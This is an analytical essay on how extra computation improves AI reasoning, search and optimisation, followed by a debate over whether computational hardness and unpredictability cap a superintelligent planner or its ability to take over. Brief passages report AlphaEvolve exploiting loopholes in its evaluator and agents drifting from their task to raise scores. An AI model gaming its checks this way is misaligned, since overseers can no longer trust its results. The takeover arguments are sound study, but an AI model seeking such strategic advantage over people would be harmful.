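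Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives a small example in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, its report on very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. If every problem had the same chance of being solved, two such runs would solve about 11 on average. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled 32 runs of GPT-5 with runs of other models of the time, and estimated that the share of problems solved would level off below 70% with further attempts. That ceiling applied only to those models, since a better model can have a useful chance on problems where its predecessors had almost none.

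Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the attempts is correct, but the user still has to find the correct one. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of wrong ones, and the user keeps the first answer it accepts. That answer is correct with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If p and f are both 1%, this is about 50%, however many attempts the model makes. Lowering f to 0.1% raises it to 91%. Harder problems therefore need more accurate checkers.

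Without a checker, the user can take the most common answer from many attempts. This works if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. If the model gives the correct answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time, more attempts make the user more likely to choose the wrong one. In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues had a model attempt each software repair in a set 250 times. The share of problems with at least one correct repair rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, and automatic tests could pick out the correct repairs. On mathematics problems without such tests, taking the most common answer stopped improving results within a few hundred attempts.

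### Longer reasoning

A model that reasons for longer can build on its earlier work, which separate attempts can't do. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Toby Ord, 2025) collects results from OpenAI and Anthropic models on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Using a hundred times more computation to answer typically raised scores from about 20% to 80%. That is 30 percentage points for every tenfold increase, so each extra point takes about 8% more computation. Ord notes that scores level off earlier or rise more slowly for some combinations of model and benchmark.

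The number of tokens needed for a given score also falls as models improve. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score that December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only by a factor of about three.

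More reasoning can also lower accuracy. In a 2025 study of such cases, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues told models that someone had an apple and an orange, added an irrelevant probability about the variety of the fruit, and asked how many fruits there were. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more likely they were to get this wrong, because they tried to use the irrelevant number. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With longer reasoning, some shifted from the most informative habit, hours of study, to less informative ones.

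Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to find a mistake or to replace a good answer with a bad one. The planner INTACT likewise did worse with its full search than with a small one.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers train reasoning models by having them attempt problems with checkable answers and making the successful responses more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

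R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held back from training, after training with compute C. R₀ is the starting level and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. With B = 2, close to the value for the paper's own training method, the model makes 80% of its total gain by twice C_mid and 94% by four times C_mid.

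Khatri and colleagues tested the formula on a model with 8 billion weights. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of processor time closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours.

The ceiling depends on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Allowing responses of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-weight one using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. By contrast, a different way of coordinating the processors mainly helped the model reach a similar ceiling sooner. A developer whose results have levelled off may therefore improve them by changing the method, even if more compute alone would achieve little.

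A ceiling is hard to see early in training because the middle of an S-shaped curve is almost straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line to two training runs, then nearly doubled the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning.

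Reinforcement learning can also reduce the benefit of repeated attempts. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving an easy problem from 30% to 90% and lowers its chance of solving a hard one from 1% to 0.01%. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model has only about a 10% chance of solving the hard one.

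Cheng and colleagues often found this pattern in mathematics, where training raised scores with one attempt but lowered them with 1,024. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, training raised the score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. In a sample of 240 questions, the trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the original model. However, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 responses to the same question. The original model may have used some of these strategies too rarely for them to appear in 16 responses.

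### How poor are the returns to reinforcement learning?

Ord argues that reinforcement learning scales much worse than longer reasoning. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included charts of scores against training compute and against the compute used to answer. A hundredfold increase in training compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while the same increase in answering compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. The training slope is about half as steep, so it would take a 10,000-fold increase in training compute to match a hundredfold increase in reasoning. Later comparisons between o1, o3 and GPT-5 were consistent with this estimate.

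Scaling up reinforcement learning was still worthwhile at first because it used so little compute. If it uses 1% as much as the earlier training on text, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by 9%, from 1.01 units to 1.1. Once the two stages use equal amounts, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 units to 11. Ord thought in October 2025 that leading developers were close to that point, and that most further gains would have to come from longer reasoning. Users would then pay for the extra computation on every problem.

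Epoch AI replied that the evidence was thin, because Ord had read the slopes from a few points on charts whose compute axes had no numbers. Better training methods can also make the slope steeper. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, their method had more than twice the slope of an older one, though the experiments were much smaller in scale than o1 or o3. Epoch AI also estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 would cost $5,000 to $10,000 a year later. This estimate may be too optimistic for practical work, because small models trained to imitate large ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere.

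Both arguments can be right. With a fixed method, each tenfold increase in training compute may improve results only slightly, while better methods and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of reaching a given result. The dispute is hard to settle because developers rarely publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning.

### How errors accumulate

If every step of a task succeeds independently with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, a model completes n steps with probability pⁿ. It therefore succeeds half the time on tasks of length

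n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

n is about 69 steps if p is 99% and 693 if p is 99.9%. At such low error rates, n is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles n. A small improvement on each step can therefore make a great difference to a long task.

Akshit Sinha, Arvindh Arun and colleagues made this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They tested how well models carry out long tasks that need no planning. They gave each model a table of words and numbers, then named some of the words at each turn. The model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

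The models also became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted errors into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. The researchers call this effect *self-conditioning*. Larger models were still susceptible, but models that reasoned before each answer mostly avoided it. GPT-5 with reasoning could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

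Self-conditioning makes a model more likely to make further mistakes after its first one, which violates the assumption that steps are independent. This makes no difference to the success rate if a single mistake ruins the task. It matters in tasks where the model could still recover, because the model becomes more error-prone when it needs to repair the first mistake.

Error correction lets a model complete longer problems. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of steps but repairs 90% of its mistakes in time, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage. It then has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps without lasting damage, compared with 69 steps if it repaired none of its mistakes.

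Checking intermediate results also makes repeated attempts much more efficient. At 95% accuracy per step, a model completes a 100-step task in only 0.6% of attempts. If it can check only the final result, it needs about 117 full attempts for an even chance of success. If it can check every step and redo the ones that fail, it finishes the task in about 105 steps on average. The thief with the twelve-dial lock had the same advantage when each dial clicked at the correct digit.

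Ord applied the idea of a constant risk to time in an earlier essay, *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, its success rate is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h).

Here t is how long the task takes a skilled person, and h is the *half-life*, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as h, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. An agent with a half-life of eight hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about seven minutes.

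Ord found that this curve roughly fitted data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents on software and research tasks. But METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute ones. The half-life model predicts 80% success at 19 minutes, so the agent's success declined more gradually with task length than the model predicts. This could be because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, or because agents correct some of their errors. Human success rates also fell more slowly on long tasks than they would under a constant risk of failure. The half-life model is a useful rule of thumb for how reliability falls with task length, but a good fit would not prove that errors are independent.

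### Searching over plans

An agent can also use extra computation to compare several courses of action. *PLAN-MCTS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of doing this on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of websites such as shops and discussion forums. The first method searches over individual actions, such as clicks and typing, while the second searches over *subplans*, such as "filter results by price", and leaves the individual actions to a separate part of the program.

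Searching over subplans makes the search tree much smaller. If a task takes eight clicks and the agent considers three options for each, there are 6,561 possible sequences. Grouping the clicks into three subplans with three options each reduces that to 27.

Plan-MCTS uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search. It picks a promising subplan, carries it out on the website, and scores it. The score is zero if the subplan was not completed, and otherwise it is a language model's estimate of the progress towards the goal. If a subplan fails, Plan-MCTS calls the model again to try to repair it. The table shows the share of tasks completed with two language models.

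| Method | Qwen3-VL-32B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Simple search over actions | 29.3% | 45.5% |
| Tree search over actions | 29.3% | 45.8% |
| Simple search over plans | 34.8% | 50.0% |
| Tree search over plans (Plan-MCTS) | 38.8% | 55.3% |

Zhang and colleagues then increased the search budget on the shopping and forum tasks and measured performance against total tokens used. Plan-MCTS kept improving, while the search over actions used more tokens and hardly improved. Most of the extra actions it tried probably didn't help complete the task.

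With GPT-5-mini, the advantage did not extend to map tasks, where Plan-MCTS completed 26.1% and simple search over actions completed 28.0%. AgentOccam, which removes irrelevant material from web pages and does not use tree search, completed 45.7% of all tasks with GPT-4-Turbo, compared with 39.2% for Plan-MCTS with GPT-4o. The language models differ, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of search.

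The experiments ran on local copies of websites, where trying a bad subplan does no harm. On a real website, an agent cannot always undo a purchase or a message, so it would need a reliable world model to compare such actions safely.

### Optimisers with an automatic evaluator

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches over computer programs. The user supplies a starting program and an *evaluator*, code that scores any candidate program. Language models propose changes, the evaluator runs each new version, and AlphaEvolve keeps a varied set of good ones as starting points for more changes. It is a general-purpose optimiser because the user can change the objective by changing the evaluator.

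AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method for this case, which dated from 1969. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. On a set of more than 50 open mathematics problems, it matched the best known result for about 75% and improved on it for about 20%. Later systems have tried to use fewer evaluations. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, from September 2025, improved on AlphaEvolve's result for packing 26 circles into a square after trying only about 150 programs.

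These systems can only optimise what the evaluator measures. When Terence Tao and other mathematicians used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, they found that it was good at exploiting loopholes in the evaluator's code. More computation makes this worse, because a longer search is more likely to find any loopholes.

A noisy evaluator causes a similar problem. Deng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *From Search to Research*, asked agents to turn economic ideas into formulas for ranking shares. Each agent tested and revised its formulas on market data up to June 2024, with ten rounds of revision on each of 50 tasks. The researchers then scored the formulas on later data. The score combined investment performance with how closely the formula followed the original idea. The table shows four of the nine models.

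| Model | Score after 3 rounds | After 6 | After 10 | Cost per task for 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.5 | 87.7 | 92.5 | 117 yuan |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.4 | 73.5 | 83.4 | 3.25 yuan |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 60.3 | 27 yuan |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 | 13 yuan |

All nine models improved between the third and tenth rounds, but the gains varied greatly. Claude Opus 5 gained about four points per round up to the sixth round and just over one point per round after that. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept gaining about 2.5 points per round. After ten rounds, it scored higher than Claude Opus 5 had after three, at about a sixteenth of the cost.

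Between the third and tenth rounds, the formulas of eight of the nine models also became less faithful to the original ideas, so some of the improvement in investment performance came from departing from the task. With the same total number of rounds, several parallel searches did better than one long search, probably because they explored a wider range of formulas.

### Open problems with a fixed budget

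A proof checker is a much more reliable evaluator than a test on market data. In Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), language models had to prove or disprove 68 open conjectures, mostly posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose the conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

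Lean can confirm a complete proof but cannot measure how promising an unfinished approach is. Writing a proof in Lean can also take much more work than finding the mathematical argument. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier result whose 18-page proof took 1.2 million lines of Lean. A model that fails to produce a valid proof within the budget may therefore still have had the mathematical idea.

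Each of five models had one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none. Astra disproved problem 74 for $218 and proved problem 126 for $247. At $300 for each of its 68 attempts, Astra's cost would be about $10,000 per solution.

Adamczewski and Bloom also report further attempts with Astra. Across all attempts, it solved five of the 68 and cost more than $220,000.

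| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets have different sums | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring infinite graphs | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 548 | Trees within dense graphs | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
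| 571 | Graphs that avoid a given pattern | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The total is $44,000 per solved problem, but comparing this with $10,000 would not show how much a larger budget helps, because the extra attempts had different budgets and agent settings, and some problems received more attempts than others. Part of the money was also spent on solving problems 74 and 126 another eight times. A controlled comparison would change only the budget or the number of attempts, and would treat every problem alike.

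An accident in the original run comes closer to one. Astra's prices were not yet public, so the program that tracked spending used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. The run therefore cost more than $35,000, although Adamczewski and Bloom put it at roughly $20,000. Astra also disproved problem 1 in this run, but they left this solution out of the score because it had cost $405. The same 68 attempts produced two solutions by $300 and a third by about $550. One extra solution is not enough to estimate a trend, and Astra might have worked differently if it had been told its true budget.

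The costs of individual solutions suggest that many short attempts can't always replace a longer one. Two of the six solutions to problem 74 cost less than $100, but every solution to problem 126 cost more than $150. If these costs are typical, three $100 attempts would have a fair chance of solving problem 74 but little chance of solving problem 126.

Of the 63 conjectures that Astra never solved, it attempted 56 between two and five times each, failing all 172 attempts. If these 56 all had the same chance of success per attempt, that chance would probably be below 2%. But the chances surely differ, and a problem with a 20% chance would remain unsolved after three attempts about half the time. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed solutions from any source to 17 of the 68 conjectures. Many of these solutions came from a collection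 of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Other AI systems could therefore solve some of the problems that Astra had failed to solve, though the page does not give the cost of those solutions.

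## Does the difficulty of planning limit what a smarter planner can achieve?

Some writers argue from complexity theory that a machine far more intelligent than people would achieve little more than people do. Hard problems take every planner a long time, and if the work grows exponentially with the size of a problem, extra intelligence soon stops helping. A separate argument is that no planner can prepare in detail for events it cannot foresee. Computational difficulty and unpredictability can each occur without the other. Guessing a fair coin toss takes no computation, and more computation doesn't improve the guess. Finding a cipher's key may take longer than the age of the universe, even though the key is already fixed.

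### Naam's argument from complexity

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argues against a *hard takeoff*, in which an AI designs a more intelligent AI, which designs another, each faster than the last. He first published the argument in 2014. His evidence comes from chemistry, where simulating molecules is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computation than it did in the 1950s. Solving the exact equations is impractical for more than a few electrons, and even with the fastest approximate methods, the work grows with the square of the problem's size.

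In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen quotes Naam's original example. Suppose designing a mind of level N takes N² units of work, and a designer of level N completes N units. An AI of level 2 completes two units, which is enough to design a mind of level √2 ≈ 1.41, or about 70% of its own level.

Branwen objects that the AI could copy itself, which would produce a mind at 100% of its level with almost no work. The example also doesn't explain how the first AI was built. A level-2 mind takes four units of work, so a human team of level 1 would have needed four periods to build it. If the AI also gets four periods, it completes eight units and reaches level √8 ≈ 2.83, 41% above its own. This matches the updated post, where Naam gives improvements of 40%, then 19%, then less each time, up to an overall doubling.

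Both versions follow the rule

next level = √(cN),

where c is the work that a designer of level 1 completes in each generation. The levels approach c, which is 1 in the original example and 4 in the updated one. The last column of the table shows what happens if the later designers also have more resources, such as processors or copies of themselves.

| Generation | c = 1 | c = 4 | c = 4, resources doubling from the third generation on |
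|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 1.41 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Third | 1.19 | 3.36 | 4.76 |
| Fourth | 1.09 | 3.67 | 8.72 |
| Fifth | 1.04 | 3.83 | 16.7 |
| In the long run | 1 | 4 | doubles every generation |

The ceiling therefore depends on resources staying fixed, and also on how Naam measures intelligence. In a follow-up post he defined it as the ability to do AI research, so a mind of level 2 does twice as much research as one of level 1. If it did four times as much, the work completed would grow as fast as the work required, and with c = 4 the level would double every generation without any extra resources. Complexity theory cannot determine which assumption is right.

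*The singularity is still closer than it appears* (Hertling, 2014), also by a novelist, compares the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying poorly known quantities. Naam's ceiling likewise depends on c and the exponent, which nobody has measured. Even a ceiling of 4 would allow an AI four times the research ability of the team that built the first AI.

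Naam's second argument, which does not depend on these numbers, is that companies are already more intelligent than any person and already work on improving themselves. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help to design the next ones. Yet the time computing power takes to double has stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that such a loop need not produce runaway improvement, though ten doublings at a constant pace still multiply computing power by about a thousand.

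### Myhrvold and Adams

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued in Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us* that people who can make progress on problems that will always be difficult or impossible for computers need not fear for work, at least for now. Theorists have proved that such problems exist. Myhrvold also pointed out that NASA employs far more programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists today than it employed human "computers" in the 1960s, although machines have become a billion times more capable. Each advance opened up new kinds of problems, and people had to work out how to program them.

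The conclusion holds only if people remain better than machines at hard problems, and the difficulty of a problem is no reason to expect that. Branwen points out that chess and Go, which Myhrvold mentions, are computationally hard in this sense, and machines beat people at both.

Keith Adams's essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, published on the website of the investment firm Pebblebed, applies complexity theory to the dangers of AI. He argues that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence because it has no technical definition, whereas hardness has one that applies to every possible program. In his view, a superintelligence would face hard problems everywhere, just as people do, and engineers could add more on purpose, as cryptographers do when they design a cipher.

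Adams's case is strongest where a defender can choose the problem, as in cryptography, and weaker for problems that arise naturally. Researchers have solved one of his examples, the travelling salesman problem, exactly for tens of thousands of stops. An attacker can also avoid solving the hard problem. Branwen describes how the US National Security Agency, according to documents that Edward Snowden leaked, read encrypted messages without solving the mathematical problem behind the encryption. It planted hardware in computers intercepted in the post, stole keys and exploited software bugs.

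The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, in *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, says P ≠ NP would not prevent computers from replacing mathematicians, though people often believe it would. He thinks it suggests only that machines that overtake us will, like us, lack a general method for automating mathematical discovery. Human mathematicians make progress because they have useful heuristics and mostly ask questions connected to existing theory, which tend to have answers they can find. A machine could do the same with better heuristics.

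### Five premises

Branwen reconstructs the complexity argument as a chain of premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to hard complexity classes.
2. Agents can solve such problems only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve problems only slightly larger than other agents can.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
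5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all five premises are true, and many small effects still add up to a small one, then AI will change little. Branwen considers each premise questionable or false.

The first two assume that typical instances are as hard as the hardest ones. Quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists, takes about n² steps in the worst case but typically a small multiple of n log₂ n. For a million items, n² is a trillion and n log₂ n is about 20 million. Programmers use Quicksort because the bad cases are rare. They also use methods that have a small chance of error. One test for prime numbers wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so the chance that 50 independent runs all accept it is less than 1 in 10³⁰. Planners avoid much of the remaining difficulty by accepting solutions that are close to optimal, as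 chemists do when they use approximate equations.

Aaronson agrees that the instances people meet often have structure that makes them easy, and that the goal is often just to beat a competitor. But he warns that when people insist on the best possible solution, they often run into the hard instances.

The third premise is true for some rates of growth and false for others. Suppose a planner can now solve problems of size 100. The table shows the size it could solve in the same time if it were much faster, either because it had more processors or because each step was more efficient.

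| How the work grows | A thousand times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 3,162 | 100,000 |
| n³ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.1ⁿ | 172 | 245 |
| 2ⁿ | 110 | 120 |

"Only slightly larger" fairly describes the last row. But in Naam's own chemistry example, where the work grows as n², a millionfold speed-up allows problems a thousand times larger. A more intelligent planner might also find a better algorithm. If it reduced the growth in work from 2ⁿ to 1.1ⁿ, a trillion steps would be enough for problems of size 290 instead of 40.

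For the fourth premise, Branwen gives evidence from animal brains. A mouse has 71 million neurons, 284 times as many as a fly, but it is hard to argue that it is 284 times as clever. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse, and a person has 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron seems to have added less than the one before, yet the increase from cat to human produced a species that has been to the Moon. Accumulated culture probably accounts for much of that difference, but the example still shows that diminishing returns measured in one unit are compatible with enormous effects measured in another.

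Competition can also turn small advantages into large rewards. Shipping companies have profit margins of only a few per cent, so one that cuts its costs by another 1 or 2% through better planning gains a major advantage over its rivals. The fourth premise is more plausible where nobody is competing. A farmer who plans the harvest 1% better probably harvests about 1% more.

Branwen disputes the fifth premise by arguing that small advantages accumulate. He compares Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016, with the world champion Magnus Carlsen at his peak. The gap in their ratings implies that Komodo would score 94% in a single game, and Branwen calculates that it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. These figures ignore draws and compare ratings from different pools of players, but a player with the edge in each game is still more likely to win a match than a single game.

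Branwen also notes that software is easy to copy. Naam expects the first AI smarter than a person to fall far short of the tens of thousands of people who contributed to building it. Copies could make up much of that difference if they can divide the work. Hard problems would be just as hard for each copy, but the copies could solve many easier ones at the same time.

Part of the complexity argument still holds despite these objections. If P ≠ PSPACE, no general planner can solve every instance efficiently, and a well-designed cipher with a long key should resist even an extremely intelligent attacker who has no other way in. Where the work doubles with each unit of problem size and no better algorithm exists, a planner that runs a million times faster can solve problems only about 20 units larger in the same time. These limits rule out an all-powerful planner, but we cannot infer from them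 alone how far a planner could get ahead of people, because that depends on how close people already are to the limits.

### Barak and Edelman's argument from unpredictability

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that people may already be near the limit in long-range planning. They expect AI to surpass people in software engineering, design and parts of science. These are *short-term* tasks in their sense, because someone can evaluate the product on its own merits, as an engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds it. A country's strategy for the next generation is a long-term task, because nobody can judge it with confidence until it has been tried.

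Barak and Edelman's main claim is that skill in processing information brings diminishing returns as the horizon grows. Advanced methods forecast tomorrow's weather much better than simple ones, but their advantage shrinks with each further day until the best forecast is little better than the seasonal average. They think companies and countries are similar, because they depend on large numbers of people who are hard to predict. If they are right, elaborate plans with many branches, like those of a chess program, would be of little use.

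They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against one run entirely by AI. They think the all-AI company would have little or no advantage. They also doubt that a board would trust an AI whose strategy couldn't be explained briefly and would work only if the company followed it for years.

Part of Barak and Edelman's evidence comes from tests that the Swedish army gives its recruits. Men who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored 1.2 standard deviations above average but earned a third as much as the chief executives. Barak and Edelman argue that if cognitive skill were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, who score about three standard deviations above average.

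The same data can support a different reading. Chief executives' scores rise with the size of the company, from 0.4 standard deviations above average for companies with 10 to 24 employees to 0.6 for those with 25 to 249 and 0.85 for the largest. We would also expect a moderate average if leadership depends on many abilities. If success depended equally on 16 independent traits and boards chose people from the top 0.1% overall, those chosen would average only 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on each trait. Cognitive ability would then explain only a sixteenth of the variation in success among people, as Barak and Edelman might expect, but a machine could exceed the human range on several of the traits at once.

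### How far ahead prediction can reach

In a *chaotic* system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially until they dominate the outcome. Suppose a forecaster's measurement is wrong by a small amount d, and the error grows at a rate L times its current size. After time t, the error is

e(t) = d · e^(Lt).

The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest tolerable size, D. Setting d · e^(LT) = D and solving for T gives

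T = (1/L) ln(D/d).

If errors double every two days, L is ln 2 / 2 ≈ 0.35 per day. A forecaster whose initial error is 1% of the largest tolerable error can predict 13.3 days ahead. Each tenfold improvement in measurement precision adds 6.6 days. Doubling the range to 26.6 days therefore requires measurements 100 times more precise, and doubling it again requires measurements 10,000 times more precise than those.

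Better measurements probably help less with real weather. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that forecasts of day-to-day weather outside the tropics were useful up to about ten days ahead, and that cutting the initial error to a tenth would add at most five days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz had argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones. The growth rate L then rises as the initial error gets smaller, so forecasts may have a fixed limit even with nearly perfect measurements.

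But some chaotic systems are predictable for a very long time. The astronomer Jacques Laskar found that errors in calculating the planets' orbits grow about tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows to only 150 metres after 10 million years, but after 100 million years it is as large as the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

The formula supports Barak and Edelman's claim that returns diminish, but not their suggestion that people are already near the limit. Whether they are depends on how precise human judgement is now. If people's initial error is 1% of the error they can tolerate, a planner with a thousandth of that initial error could see 2.5 times as far ahead. People also vary widely in how well they forecast. In tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best forecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than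 ordinary participants predicted events 100 days away.

Barak and Edelman cite Tetlock's advice to concentrate on questions of intermediate difficulty, because simple rules are enough for easy questions and even sophisticated models do no better than chance on the hardest. On this view, a better planner would have a wider range of questions worth thinking about, but successive improvements would raise the upper limit of difficulty by less and less.

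### Acting without foresight

A planner can control an unstable system that it cannot predict. Suppose a person balances a light one-metre pole on one hand, with a weight at the top. If the hand doesn't move, a lean of one millimetre grows to ten centimetres in about a second and a half. If the person corrects the lean every tenth of a second, it grows by only 37% between corrections. Frequent corrections can keep the pole upright indefinitely, without predicting where it will be in a minute.

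Feedback of this kind requires accurate observation, a fast enough response and the ability to undo mistakes. It works well for setting prices and stock levels, but badly for deciding whether to build a nuclear power station, because that decision takes years to show results and is very expensive to reverse. Where feedback works, an AI that observes and responds faster than people has an advantage that does not depend on long plans.

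Instability can even help a planner that understands it. In the 1980s, NASA engineers redirected ISEE-3, a spacecraft already in orbit, to a comet. They needed little fuel because small course changes near the Earth and Moon have large effects later. A planner has to predict those effects accurately far enough ahead to use them, so a more skilled planner gains more from instability.

A planner can also steer towards situations that are easier to predict. Branwen quotes a saying attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." An airline that cannot predict the price of fuel can sign a contract that fixes it, and a factory that cannot predict breakdowns can keep spare parts. These precautions cost money, and people can take them too. They make long-range prediction less valuable for everyone, including an AI that is good at it.

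The weather varies within limits, and a forecast that has lost all its detail can still fall back on the seasonal average. Money, knowledge and technology can grow for a long time, so advantages in them can build up. Suppose one company grows two percentage points a year faster than another on average, and luck changes the gap between them by about ten percentage points in a typical year. The probability that the faster-growing company is ahead is only 58% after one year, but 84% after 25 years and 98% after a century. This is because a steady advantage grows in proportion to time, while the typical total effect of independent random shocks grows only with its square root. Neither company has to predict what will happen in any particular year. But the advantage has to last, and competitors often copy whatever produced it.

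Barak and Edelman can accept much of this, because they grant that short-term AI will be very powerful. But they doubt that an AI pursuing long-term goals of its own would dominate people assisted by short-term AI, since those people could also respond quickly and invest in growth. One reader objected in a comment that an AI needs to find only one field in which long-range strategy gives it a decisive advantage, so a general tendency towards diminishing returns does not rule this out. The objection is fair, and Barak and Edelman say they have not proved their claims, but the AI would also have to find that field and carry out its strategy before others noticed.

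They also expect long-range planners to be difficult to train, because the chance of reaching a distant reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps if any step can lead to a dead end. Chess programs can return to an earlier position and try another move, which is rarely possible in business or politics.

### Evidence from forecasting

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that some tasks have a high *irreducible error*, caused by chance in the events themselves, and that trained people's error is already close to this minimum. They therefore made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

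Forecasting contests commonly use the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If an event has a 30% chance, even a perfect forecaster averages 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 40% averages 0.22, so better forecasting can lower that score by at most 0.01.

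ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares how well language models and people forecast events. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best language model at the time. Lower scores are better. The institute extrapolated the trend and estimated that language models would catch up around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

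Contests on the forecasting website Metaculus had similar results in 2025. In the second quarter, its professional forecasters still clearly beat the best automated systems. That summer, a system built by the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in a contest open to the public. The contest rewards entrants who keep their forecasts up to date, which is much easier for a program than for a person with other work to do.

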